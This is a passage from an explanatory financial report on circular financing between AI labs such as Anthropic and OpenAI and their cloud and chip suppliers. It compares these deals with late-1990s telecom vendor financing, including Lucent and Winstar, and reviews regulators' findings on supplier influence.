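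The gains also brought in no cash, so Amazon subtracts them when it calculates operating cash flow. Its free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Net income alone made Amazon appear to be growing much richer in the first half of 2026, while its building programme was using more cash than its business produced.

By the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $74.2 billion, including $42.2 billion in notes that it had not yet converted into shares. Gains on those notes go directly to shareholders' equity rather than to profit until Amazon converts them, so the timing of a conversion can move several billion dollars of profit from one quarter to another.

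Anthropic, by contrast, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it had paid out none of this money. Without those changes, its loss would have been about $8.3 billion.

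Now that Anthropic is listed, a 10% fall in its shares from the IPO price would cut Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $16 billion, nearly as much as AWS earned in the third quarter.

### Why Microsoft's accounts show losses instead

Microsoft has used the equity method for its stake in OpenAI because the stake is large, at about 27% after the 2025 restructuring. This method applies when an investor has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it. The investor reports its share of the company's profits or losses each quarter and doesn't revalue the stake when a funding round sets a higher price.

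If the supplier in the invented deal owned 25% of a lab that lost $8 billion a year, it would report a $2 billion loss on the stake each year. After three years, its books would show the $10 billion stake at $4 billion, even if new investors were paying twice the price it had paid.

OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, when OpenAI's restructuring took effect, Microsoft recorded a $7.6 billion gain, about a fifth of its $38.5 billion net income. The equity method treats a fall in an investor's percentage stake much like a partial sale, so Microsoft could report a gain without receiving cash. Amazon's and Microsoft's profits therefore don't reliably show which of them invested in the better lab.

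### Funding rounds led by a supplier

A supplier that invests in a funding round can help set the price at which it revalues the shares it already owns. Suppose a cloud provider bought a tenth of a lab for $2 billion and later invests another $5 billion at a price that values the lab at $100 billion before the new money. Its original shares are worth $10 billion at that price, so it reports an $8 billion gain in the same quarter that it pays out $5 billion.

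The provider also has little reason to push for a lower valuation. If it agreed to value the same lab at $110 billion, it would overpay for its new shares by about $0.4 billion, but its reported profit would rise by another $1 billion. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant whom Roytburg quoted, found it "interesting" that Google could "control or influence the value of one of their own assets".

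Outside investors limit how far suppliers can inflate a lab's valuation, because an investor with no earlier shares and no compute to sell loses money by overpaying. Anthropic's Series H round in the second quarter of 2026 raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and Amazon provided only $5 billion of it. With 8% of the money, Amazon is unlikely to have set the price alone, though other suppliers may have taken part. In November, public investors in the IPO paid a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, including the new money. This is good evidence that Amazon's large gains in the spring did not come from an inflated private price.

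Outside investors know that Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic computing capacity and more money, and the price they pay reflects those promises. Their willingness to pay it is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would be worth on its own.

Differences between share classes can also distort a valuation. Investors in a new round often get rights that older shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company fails, so a supplier that valued its older shares at the new price would overstate their worth. Alphabet says it accounts for the rights attached to the shares it holds, but the adjustment depends on its judgement.

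### How much of the order books comes from two labs

A supplier's order backlog is its contracted sales not yet delivered, listed in US accounts as remaining performance obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of the backlog at the biggest cloud companies.

| Supplier | Order backlog | Lab's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, November 2025 | $523bn | OpenAI, about $300bn | About 57% |
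| Microsoft, December 2025 | $625bn | OpenAI, about $281bn | About 45% |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $364bn | OpenAI, up to $138bn | Up to 38% |
| Google Cloud, June 2026 | $514bn | Anthropic, about $115bn | About 22% |

Only Microsoft's percentage comes from the company itself. The others are estimates based on each backlog and the labs' published or reported commitments. They assume that the supplier had counted the whole commitment by that date, and leave out any smaller contracts. Amazon's figure also predates Anthropic's promise of $110 billion, which would raise the two labs' share to about 52% if nothing else had changed.

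Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in a single quarter in 2025. Google Cloud's nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). One new contract with a lab can produce most of such an increase, though investors often read a growing backlog as a sign of broad demand.

A large contract with a lab isn't necessarily circular. Oracle has the highest share in the table, but it doesn't own part of OpenAI. Its risk is that OpenAI, which gets some of its money from other suppliers and investors, runs out of it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google face the same kind of risk and could also lose money on their stakes in the labs.

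The backlogs also differ in how firm they are. Alphabet leaves out contracts that customers can cancel, and subtracts payments to customers when it gets no distinct good or service in return. It expects to deliver just over half of its backlog within two years, while Amazon's contracts have 5.5 years left on average. AIStockWire labels $441.7 billion of Anthropic's compute contracts as non-cancelable, and doesn't give that label to any other buyer's contracts, including OpenAI's.

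Suppliers' share prices already react to news about the labs. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, compared with a figure of about $70 billion that had circulated among investors. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Much of the gap between the two revenue figures arose because investors had raised OpenAI's to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales through cloud partners.

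### Are the sales real?

The sales reported from the main arrangements are real, contrary to the harshest charge against these deals. Alphabet records revenue only when control of the goods or services has passed to the customer and payment is probable, and other US companies follow the same standard. That standard should rule out hidden side deals like those behind the revenue that Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker, misreported in 2000. Data centres also run close to capacity, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* argues from this that new ones could soon add about as much to US output as their construction did.

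High chip use, though, is weak evidence about who pays, because a lab may keep thousands of chips busy training a model with its shareholders' money before any customer has paid for the work. Circular financing can even affect the test of whether payment is probable, since a lab that has just received $10 billion from its supplier can clearly pay its next bill.

The accounts don't show how much the labs would have bought without the suppliers' money, which would be more useful to know. In the invented deal, the supplier would report the same figures whether the lab could have bought all $30 billion of chips without help or only $15 billion.

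Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* accepts that demand for AI is real, but warns that a chipmaker with a large stake in a lab might push the lab to take more chips in time for the chipmaker to meet a quarterly sales target. Morningstar doesn't think this has happened, partly because such moves tend to end badly for chipmakers.

Anthropic could have provided at most 13% of the combined revenue of AWS and Google Cloud in the third quarter of 2026. Its accounts show a compute and infrastructure bill of $9.9 billion for the quarter, while the two cloud businesses had revenue of $76.7 billion, according to Xinhua's reports on Amazon and Alphabet. Even if the whole bill had gone to them, it would have accounted for at most about a third of their combined growth since the same quarter of 2025, which was roughly $29 billion. OpenAI's spending would raise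 both shares, but OpenAI has not published a comparable bill. The labs matter much more to the cloud companies' order books than to sales already made, so most of the doubt concerns revenue that the suppliers expect to report later.

Anthropic also sells through its suppliers. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Most of the buyers are presumably outside businesses, but the percentage doesn't separate them from cloud companies that use Anthropic's models in their own products.

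Several other useful figures are missing from the accounts. Suppliers don't report how much of a lab's payments they funded. US companies have to disclose when a customer provides at least 10% of a year's revenue, but no such threshold applies to order backlogs. Suppliers also don't have to estimate what they would have sold without their investments.

The next few quarters should provide better evidence about Anthropic. With the money from its IPO, it can buy compute for some time without drawing on the rest of the money Amazon and Google have promised. If its orders keep growing while that money goes unused, its demand probably doesn't depend on suppliers' cash. Its demand may still depend on investors' cash, and only spending by its own customers can show whether it does.

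## What happened when telecom suppliers financed their customers, and how AI compares

The closest precedent for circular financing in AI is from the late 1990s, when makers of telecom equipment lent billions of dollars to young phone and internet companies, which spent the money on the lenders' equipment. Sales looked strong until 2000 and 2001, when other investors stopped funding the borrowers and many of those customers failed. A lawsuit from the period produced a detailed account of how one supplier treated a customer that depended on it.

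### How the equipment makers became lenders

The United States opened its local phone markets to new competitors in 1996, just as internet use was taking off. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that both make sense only given the changes in technology and regulation, and that market forecasts at the time were highly inaccurate.

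One popular claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it doubled about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. A carrier that planned its network around the first rate would have built far more capacity than it could sell, even though its market was growing very fast.

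Many new companies built redundant networks at the same time, first in long-distance fibre, then in local service and then in wireless, according to strategy+business' *Irrational Exuberance*. William Kennard, who chaired the US telecoms regulator during the boom, told PBS in *boom and bust the telecommunications industry* that the attitude was "if they build it, they will come".

The largest equipment makers, including Lucent, Nortel and Cisco, lent to their new customers because those companies had little revenue and could otherwise borrow only at high rates. Lucent committed $5.7 billion of credit to customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Nortel had $4.1 billion in commitments at the end of that year, and Cisco offered $1.1 billion in early 2001. The table lists some of the loans eWeek described, as of spring 2001.

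| Supplier | Customer | Credit | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | Leap Wireless | $1.35bn credit line | Leap had borrowed and still owed $111m |
| Lucent | TeleCorp PCS | $425m | Lucent had given it more time |
| Cisco | ICG Communications | $180m | ICG had gone bankrupt |
| Cisco | Rhythms NetConnections | $75m | Rhythms was close to collapse and later went bankrupt |
| Nortel | NETtel Communications | $150m | NETtel had gone bankrupt, and the best bid for its assets was $21.4m |

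If Nortel had received all of that bid, it would have recovered 14 cents per dollar of credit. Leap's case shows that customers may draw much less than the limit a supplier announces, as with Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI.

Nortel cut its commitments to $2.8 billion within three months. IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model* reported that Lucent was also retreating from vendor financing as customers bought less or went out of business. Lawrence Surtees, an analyst at IDC Canada, told the publication that "big, smart companies blew off business fundamentals".

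Bad loans were probably not the suppliers' biggest loss. The three companies' credit commitments totaled about $11 billion. By PBS's figures, Cisco alone lost $350 billion of market value, about 32 times as much. Lucent lost $16.2 billion in its 2001 financial year, nearly three times all the credit it had committed in 2000. The main problem was that customers stopped buying, including some that had never borrowed from the suppliers. Vendor financing made this worse by encouraging suppliers to expand for orders that would not last.

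### Lucent and Winstar

Winstar was a New York carrier that connected office buildings to phone and internet service through radio dishes on their roofs. In 1998 Lucent agreed to supply and help build its network, and to finance up to $2 billion of the work. The deal let Winstar build without first raising the whole cost from banks or bondholders, and it gave Lucent a large customer for its equipment.

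The relationship changed as Lucent struggled to meet the sales growth it had led investors to expect. Near the end of a quarter, Lucent's staff would press Winstar to place orders that counted towards that quarter's revenue, including for equipment Winstar did not yet need. Winstar could hardly refuse because it relied on Lucent's loans to keep building. The purchases added to its debt, which made it more dependent on the next loan.

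In September 2000, the last month of Lucent's financial year, Winstar agreed to a large software purchase. Lucent recorded $125 million of revenue from it and withdrew the figure two months later. In October, Lucent's board dismissed its chief executive, Richard McGinn.

In December 2000 Winstar borrowed $200 million from Siemens, another equipment maker, and used $188.2 million of it to repay Lucent. In the spring of 2001 Lucent refused to advance more money, and on 18 April Winstar filed for bankruptcy with about $5 billion of debt. Another company bought Winstar's operating business that December for about $42.5 million.

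### Why the court called Lucent an insider

US bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover certain payments that a failing company made to one creditor shortly before it filed, because those payments leave less for other creditors. The trustee can normally go back 90 days, or a year if the creditor was an insider, such as a director, since insiders know earlier that a company is in trouble and can arrange to be paid first. Lucent received the Siemens money more than four months before the bankruptcy, so it could keep the money unless it was an insider.

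Christine Schubert, Winstar's trustee, sued Lucent for the $188.2 million and won. The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the result in February 2009, in *In re Winstar Communications*. Lucent argued that the money had never belonged to Winstar, because Siemens had lent it to repay Lucent. The judges rejected this argument and ordered Lucent to return the payment, Courthouse News reported.

The most important part of the ruling concerns how much power makes a creditor an insider. Lucent argued for a test of actual control, under which it would have been an insider only if it had run Winstar much as a parent company runs a subsidiary. The judges decided that a close relationship could be enough if the two companies did not deal at arm's length. According to Davis Polk's *Important Third Circuit Decision Finds a Lender and Contractual Counterparty to Be*, they relied on Lucent's "ability to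 coerce" Winstar into transactions, including some against Winstar's interests, and on its use of that ability. vLex's *Creditor That Used Debtor As Mere Instrumentality Qualifies As Non-Statutory Insider* describes the finding in stronger terms, saying that Lucent used its customer as a "mere instrumentality" to inflate its own revenue.

*PA Federal Business Decisions Volume 14, No. 2* notes that the same court upheld a finding that Lucent had breached a contract with Winstar. But the appeals court softened one penalty by placing Lucent's remaining claims behind only those of the other creditors. The bankruptcy court had also placed them behind those of Winstar's shareholders.

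Lucent gained this power without a majority of Winstar's shares, because Winstar needed its next loan. A contract that gives a supplier no votes is therefore weak proof of an AI lab's independence if the lab will soon need more money that only the supplier will provide. US bankruptcy law automatically treats a company with at least 20% of the voting shares as an insider, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic don't carry general votes. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a trustee would probably have to use either company's behaviour to argue that it was an insider, as Schubert did with Lucent.

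The ruling has limits as a precedent. A lender that merely insists on repayment, or refuses a new loan, does not become an insider. Winstar also had much less choice than today's leading labs. Its alternatives ran out as the market fell, while Anthropic can go to several suppliers and raised $91.6 billion from public investors in November 2026. Morningstar's analysts warned that a chipmaker might pressure a lab as Lucent pressured Winstar, though they doubt that any has.

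### Hidden terms at Lucent and swaps at Qwest

Lucent's financing of Winstar was not itself fraud, but in May 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a separate case over what Lucent had told investors. It alleged that Lucent had improperly recorded about $1.15 billion of revenue and $470 million of pre-tax profit in its 2000 financial year. The SEC said staff had offered customers credits and other incentives to buy, in side agreements that they hid or left out of the accounts. The Winstar software deal was one of these transactions, and the SEC charged a former Winstar executive along with nine people from Lucent. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty for its lack of cooperation.

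The hidden credits cut the price customers actually paid, so Lucent should have reported less revenue. An AI chipmaker that publishes a warrant's terms and subtracts its value from revenue does the opposite of what the SEC alleged Lucent did. A published guarantee is also very different from a secret promise to take equipment back.

The carrier Qwest inflated its revenue in another way, by selling other carriers long-term rights to use its fibre and buying similar rights from the same companies. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. If each records its sale at once but spreads the cost of its purchase over the 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and $5 million of cost in the first year. That is a $95 million profit for each, although neither has gained any cash.

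Some carriers swapped capacity because they needed each other's routes. Swaps became a problem when carriers arranged them mainly to record revenue. In September 2002 Qwest said it would remove $950 million of swap revenue from its accounts. In 2004 it agreed to pay a $250 million penalty over SEC charges that it had fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue from 1999 to 2002, partly from one-off sales of fibre capacity and equipment.

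The Qwest swaps were round-tripping when neither side needed the capacity. Lucent's early loans to Winstar were vendor financing, because Winstar needed equipment for the network it was building. The loans came closer to round-tripping when Winstar placed orders mainly to help Lucent reach a sales target. This change can happen under the same contract, between the same companies and with real goods, so the existence of a data centre does not prove that a particular order was genuine. A more useful test is whether the lab would have ordered the same chips on the same date if its supplier had no sales target.

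### Comparing telecoms with AI

| | Telecoms around 2000 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's profits | Lucent lost $16.2bn in its 2001 financial year | Nvidia earned $65.3bn in one quarter |
| Customer's revenue | Winstar had less than $1bn a year | Anthropic had $17.0bn in one quarter |
| Main forms of support | Loans | Shares, warrants, guarantees and deferred rent |
| Use of the equipment | Less than 5% of long-distance fibre in use after the crash, by widely cited estimates | Data centres close to capacity |
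| Loss of value | Fibre lasts for decades, but its price collapsed | Chips lose much of their value within a few years |

The first row is somewhat unfair to Lucent, because its figure comes from after the crash and Nvidia's from a boom. Lucent still reported a profit in its 2000 financial year. But the difference in scale is real, since Nvidia would lose less than two quarters of its current profit if it had to pay out all $118 billion of its guarantees and recovered nothing.

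Cisco may be a better comparison for Nvidia than Lucent. It was profitable before the crash, had plenty of cash and survived, although it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it could no longer sell. Nvidia has made much larger commitments to its suppliers. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026 included $279 billion of commitments for supply and capacity. That is more than twice the amount of its guarantees. In a slump, Nvidia might have more trouble with chips it had agreed to buy than with rent it had agreed to cover.

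Anthropic's revenue is the strongest evidence that AI differs from telecom. Winstar never earned enough from its customers to cover its costs, while Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were larger than its compute bill. But Anthropic's commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate, while Winstar's debts equaled about six or seven. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because Winstar had already spent the money and Anthropic will receive computing for most of what it owes. Still, Anthropic, like the telecom carriers, needs its market to keep growing very fast.

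Shares are safer than loans for the customer, but AI deals differ less from the telecom deals than this suggests. Debt made up 68% of the funding in the 14 deals that IMF staff reviewed. Nvidia has also moved closer to being a lender by going from buying OpenAI's shares to guaranteeing its rent. Nvidia's guarantees now exceed the value of all the securities it holds in other companies.

Nvidia's guarantees are about eleven times the combined customer credit of Lucent, Nortel and Cisco. The US economy is roughly three times as large in dollar terms as it was in 2000, so the guarantees are about three and a half times as large relative to the economy.

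AI data centres are heavily used, whereas most of the fibre networks stood idle, but this difference does not by itself show that today's building is better founded. Carriers often laid spare fibre on purpose, because digging a second trench costs far more than adding strands to the first. Labs and cloud companies have no similar reason to buy chips years early, so they should have fewer idle machines even if they have misjudged long-term demand. An AI glut would lower rental prices before it left data centres idle.

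How fast chips lose value matters most to lenders. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, warns that private lenders are financing AI data centre construction against collateral "with a short clock". Suppose a company borrows the full price of $10 billion of chips, repays $2 billion a year, and the chips lose 35% of their remaining value each year. The table shows the lender's position if the company stops paying, in billions of dollars.

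| Years after the purchase | Debt | Resale value | Lender's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The lender loses most if the borrower fails early, and the risk of loss is nearly gone after four years. In a slump, the chips would probably sell for less than the table assumes, which would increase the lender's loss. Broadcom promises to cover that loss for Anthropic's main chip lenders.

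Fibre companies that bought bankrupt networks cheaply in 2002 could wait for demand to arrive, and video and mobile data eventually filled much of the capacity. A buyer of idle AI chips could not wait a decade, although the buildings and power connections would remain useful. Society would therefore recover less from an AI glut than it did from the telecom one, but excess chips would depress the market for fewer years.

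### What the central banks have found

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first detailed review of how companies are financing AI data centres, in its *Financial Stability Report*. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the Fed's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together these companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. None of this counted as debt on their balance sheets, which showed about $800 billion of debt.

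The same report describes circular financing directly. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary in Chinese for the business news outlet Yicai, chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies buy with borrowed money. Chipmakers and large cloud providers also frequently take shares in those companies. Fed staff concluded that the large companies could suffer much more in a downturn than their reported liabilities suggest.

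The $3 trillion does not measure circular financing, however. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

- **Leases that had not started:** $1.14 trillion, including $329.1 billion at Microsoft.
- **Purchase and supply contracts:** $1.93 trillion, including $707.0 billion at Alphabet, some of it for energy and content.
- **Guarantees for other companies:** $115 billion, about 4% of the total.

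Seven very profitable companies have therefore agreed to spend most of the sum on their own behalf. The total is also a maximum, because it adds up payments due over decades without discounting them and, in one case, includes both the rent on a Meta campus in Louisiana and a guarantee of the same buildings' value.

The 4% understates the role of guarantees today because Cape Fear's figures stop around June 2026, before Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee. Adding that guarantee raises the share to about 7%. Broadcom's October promise to Anthropic's lenders would raise it to about 8%, if it covers roughly $55 billion as estimated earlier. Some of the companies' own leases also depend on the labs, because a cloud provider may have rented a building mainly to serve OpenAI or Anthropic. If the lab stopped paying, the provider would still owe the rent.

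Losses could reach investors far from the AI industry. Developers borrow for construction against leases with strong tenants, and Fed staff found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of that debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities involved in the construction. That figure includes loans to companies as strong as Microsoft, so it is not a forecast of losses.

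Fed governor Michael Barr argued that the difficulty of knowing who holds the risk "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Something similar happened in 2001, when investors sold the shares of strong and weak telecom companies together. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. According to the Fed's comparison with the telecom cycle, the large cloud providers could pay for much of their building from their own cash flow, at least until this year.

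The Fed also asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms which risks concerned them. AI was the most cited risk, named by 87%, up from 50% in the spring. The AI category covered share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as financing, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about circular deals in particular.

Lucent's loans to its customers went bad in the same months that its orders fell, which closely matches the IMF's concern about "wrong-way risk". Nvidia's guarantees would probably also produce losses just as its orders fell. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In 2000 a supplier could see its customers' orders without realising that they rested on optimistic traffic forecasts. A cloud provider with a large contract from a lab now has a similar problem, because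 the contract is weak evidence of what the lab's own customers will eventually pay. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*, data centres could require investment equal to 3.6% of GDP every year until 2032, so errors in forecasting demand would be very expensive.

### Nvidia's guarantees after its change of chief executive

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately, for reasons unrelated to its financing of customers. Huang had been the main public defender of those deals, and Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom he helped* (2026) described the news as a shock to an industry he had helped to fund. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over until the board names a permanent successor, according to Scribner's *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's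 interim CEO* (2026). She was still in charge when Nvidia reported its results on 17 November.

Kress is likely to be more cautious about new deals. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that she had challenged Huang before her appointment. Since taking over, she has said that Nvidia will stay selective about guarantees. But in August she had praised the revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds, so she has not rejected the practice.

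Huang's resignation did not change what Nvidia already owes. The company signed the Ohio guarantee, and the guarantee's value to SB Energy's lenders depends on Nvidia's cash and the contract's terms. A week after Huang left, Nvidia also took part in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, although it may have agreed to buy before he left.

A supplier may later stop financing a customer that depends on it. Lucent's board dismissed its chief executive, Richard McGinn, in October 2000, and within six months Lucent had refused Winstar more money. Falling sales would have forced Lucent to lend less under any leader, but Winstar's business depended on new loans from a supplier whose priorities were changing. OpenAI faces a smaller version of this problem in Ohio, where Nvidia has guaranteed part of the first stage of a project and has only an option to support the second. If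 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, or her successor declines, OpenAI will have to find another guarantor, pay more to borrow, or build less.

### Could a collapse happen again?

Smith separated two complaints. The charge that suppliers are inflating their revenue is weaker now than it was in 2000, because nothing publicly known about the main AI deals resembles Lucent's hidden credits or Qwest's swaps, and the equipment is in heavy use. The complaint that the companies have come to depend on one another financially is much stronger, and the Fed and the IMF have both raised it.

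By a rough calculation, Nvidia would lose about $228 billion, or three and a half quarters of current profit, if it paid all $118 billion of its guarantees and wrote off all $109.7 billion of its securities. A slump that severe would also cut its sales. If they fell by 60% and its gross margin stayed the same, Nvidia would make about $35 billion of gross profit a quarter and would need more than a year and a half to cover the loss. Its commitments to suppliers would add to the pressure. Nvidia would probably survive, as Cisco did, but its shareholders could lose far more than $228 billion.

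The neoclouds, the data-centre developers and any lab whose revenue stops growing are in Winstar's position, with fixed bills and far less cash than Nvidia. A neocloud that fails leaves its lenders with ageing chips, while a lab in trouble might survive by giving up more shares, spending less on new models or selling itself to one of its suppliers. After 2001, new owners bought many of the failed carriers' networks cheaply and kept them operating. An AI lab's models and data centres could also keep running after the lab loses its independence.

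## What control the money buys

Winstar depended on Lucent's loans, which let Lucent push it into purchases it didn't need without owning most of its shares. Suppliers that invest in AI labs also hold minority stakes, and they get most of their rights from contracts that outsiders rarely see. Two regulators have read some of those contracts. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives more detail on Microsoft's rights.

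The table lists the main rights that a supplier-investor can hold.

| Right | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Help elect directors and approve mergers | Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic |
| Board seat | Vote on budgets, large contracts and the choice of chief executive | Microsoft could appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board under its 2019 and 2021 agreements, but never did |
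| Observer seat | Attend board meetings without voting | Microsoft briefly had this right at OpenAI |
| Veto | Block certain decisions, such as a sale or restructuring | OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025 |
| Access to information | See the lab's finances, model performance and future computing needs | Cloud providers in the FTC study |
| First refusal on capacity | Take an order before the lab offers it to a rival | Microsoft, from January to October 2025 |
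| Licence | Use the lab's models and technology in its own products | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology |
| Revenue share | Collect part of the lab's sales | Microsoft and OpenAI paid each other a share |
| Conditions on later funding | Hold back money until the lab meets targets | Google's remaining $10 billion for Anthropic |

Some of these rights have an effect even if the holder never uses them. A cloud company may spend months designing a data centre before it can make a lab a firm offer, and it may not bother to bid if Microsoft can take the order at the last moment.

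A supplier with a licence to a lab's models has less to lose in a dispute with the lab, because it can keep selling products built on those models. The licence can also limit how the lab spends its own money. In 2025 OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed that July, and news outlets reported that one obstacle was OpenAI's reluctance to let Microsoft's licence cover Windsurf's technology.

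### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC sent orders to the five companies in January 2024, and its staff worked from documents the companies supplied up to that September. The staff found that the cloud providers held significant stakes in the labs and some rights to share their revenue. The terms also left open the possibility of a provider buying a lab outright. Some agreements gave the provider exclusive or preferential treatment, a right to be consulted, or a chance to influence the lab through a board seat.

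Labs got cheaper computing, and providers got access to some of the labs' intellectual property and data. Some terms let the companies place engineers inside each other's businesses. FTC staff warned that a provider could use what it learned to build competing products. The same information could help the provider in negotiations, since it could tell from a lab's capacity needs for the next year how badly the lab needs the next contract.

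The FTC published its findings in aggregated or anonymous form to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which provider held which right. Staff also didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. The findings are good evidence that such terms existed, but they don't show how often providers used them to change a lab's decisions.

Khan, then still the agency's chair, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in". Two of the five commissioners backed the release only in part (Ferguson, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Three days later President Trump made Ferguson chair. That August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the findings' significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

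The US Justice Department came closer to breaking up one of the partnerships. It had won a monopoly case over Google's search business, and in November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Anthropic evidently feared a forced sale more than Google's influence, but this may be weak evidence of how much influence Google had, since a rushed sale of such a large stake could have lowered the value of everyone's shares.

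### Britain's test of material influence

British merger law recognises three levels of control, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. A company with material influence can affect another company's commercial policy, one with de facto control can determine that policy in practice, and one with legal control owns a controlling interest. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal when a company first reaches any of these levels or moves up to a higher one, as long as the target is large enough in Britain.

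The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. In December 2023 the CMA began investigating whether that influence had since become de facto control. It considered Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of computing, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. In March 2025 the CMA closed the case, concluding that Microsoft had not gained de facto control but did have "a high level of material influence". OpenAI chose which models to develop and what research to pursue, and Microsoft could not appoint a director.

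The most important factor in the CMA's decision was OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's capacity in January 2025, weeks before the decision. The CMA thus accepted that a supplier might control a lab partly through compute, without a majority of votes or a seat on the board. It did not decide whether the partnership harms competition, because it had no power to go further.

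In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing Microsoft's original gain in influence had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved to a higher level of control. A supplier that invests early in a small lab can therefore gain a great deal of influence over it without any review of that investment.

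The CMA closed its two Anthropic cases in 2024. It dropped the Amazon case in September without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British sales were no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence, the same view it had reached earlier that year of Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French lab. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA used these cases to consider whether contracts, as well as minority shareholdings, can create material influence.

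Those decisions are poor evidence about Anthropic today. Google had invested $2.55 billion, according to public reports at the time of the FTC study. It has now invested about $33 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. Britain has raised the sales threshold to £100 million, but that is about 0.2% of Anthropic's current annual revenue, so Anthropic almost certainly exceeds it. To open a new case, the CMA would still have to argue that a recent deal had given Amazon or Google more control, and their lack of votes would make that harder.

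The European Commission found in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The EU's merger rules require "decisive influence", which is a stricter test than Britain's, so the finding doesn't conflict with the CMA's view that Microsoft had material influence.

### Anthropic's voting structure

Anthropic designed its shares so that money from suppliers would bring few votes. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public investors own Class A shares with one vote each, while strategic partners mostly own Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote on general matters. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote but has no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects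 a majority of the directors.

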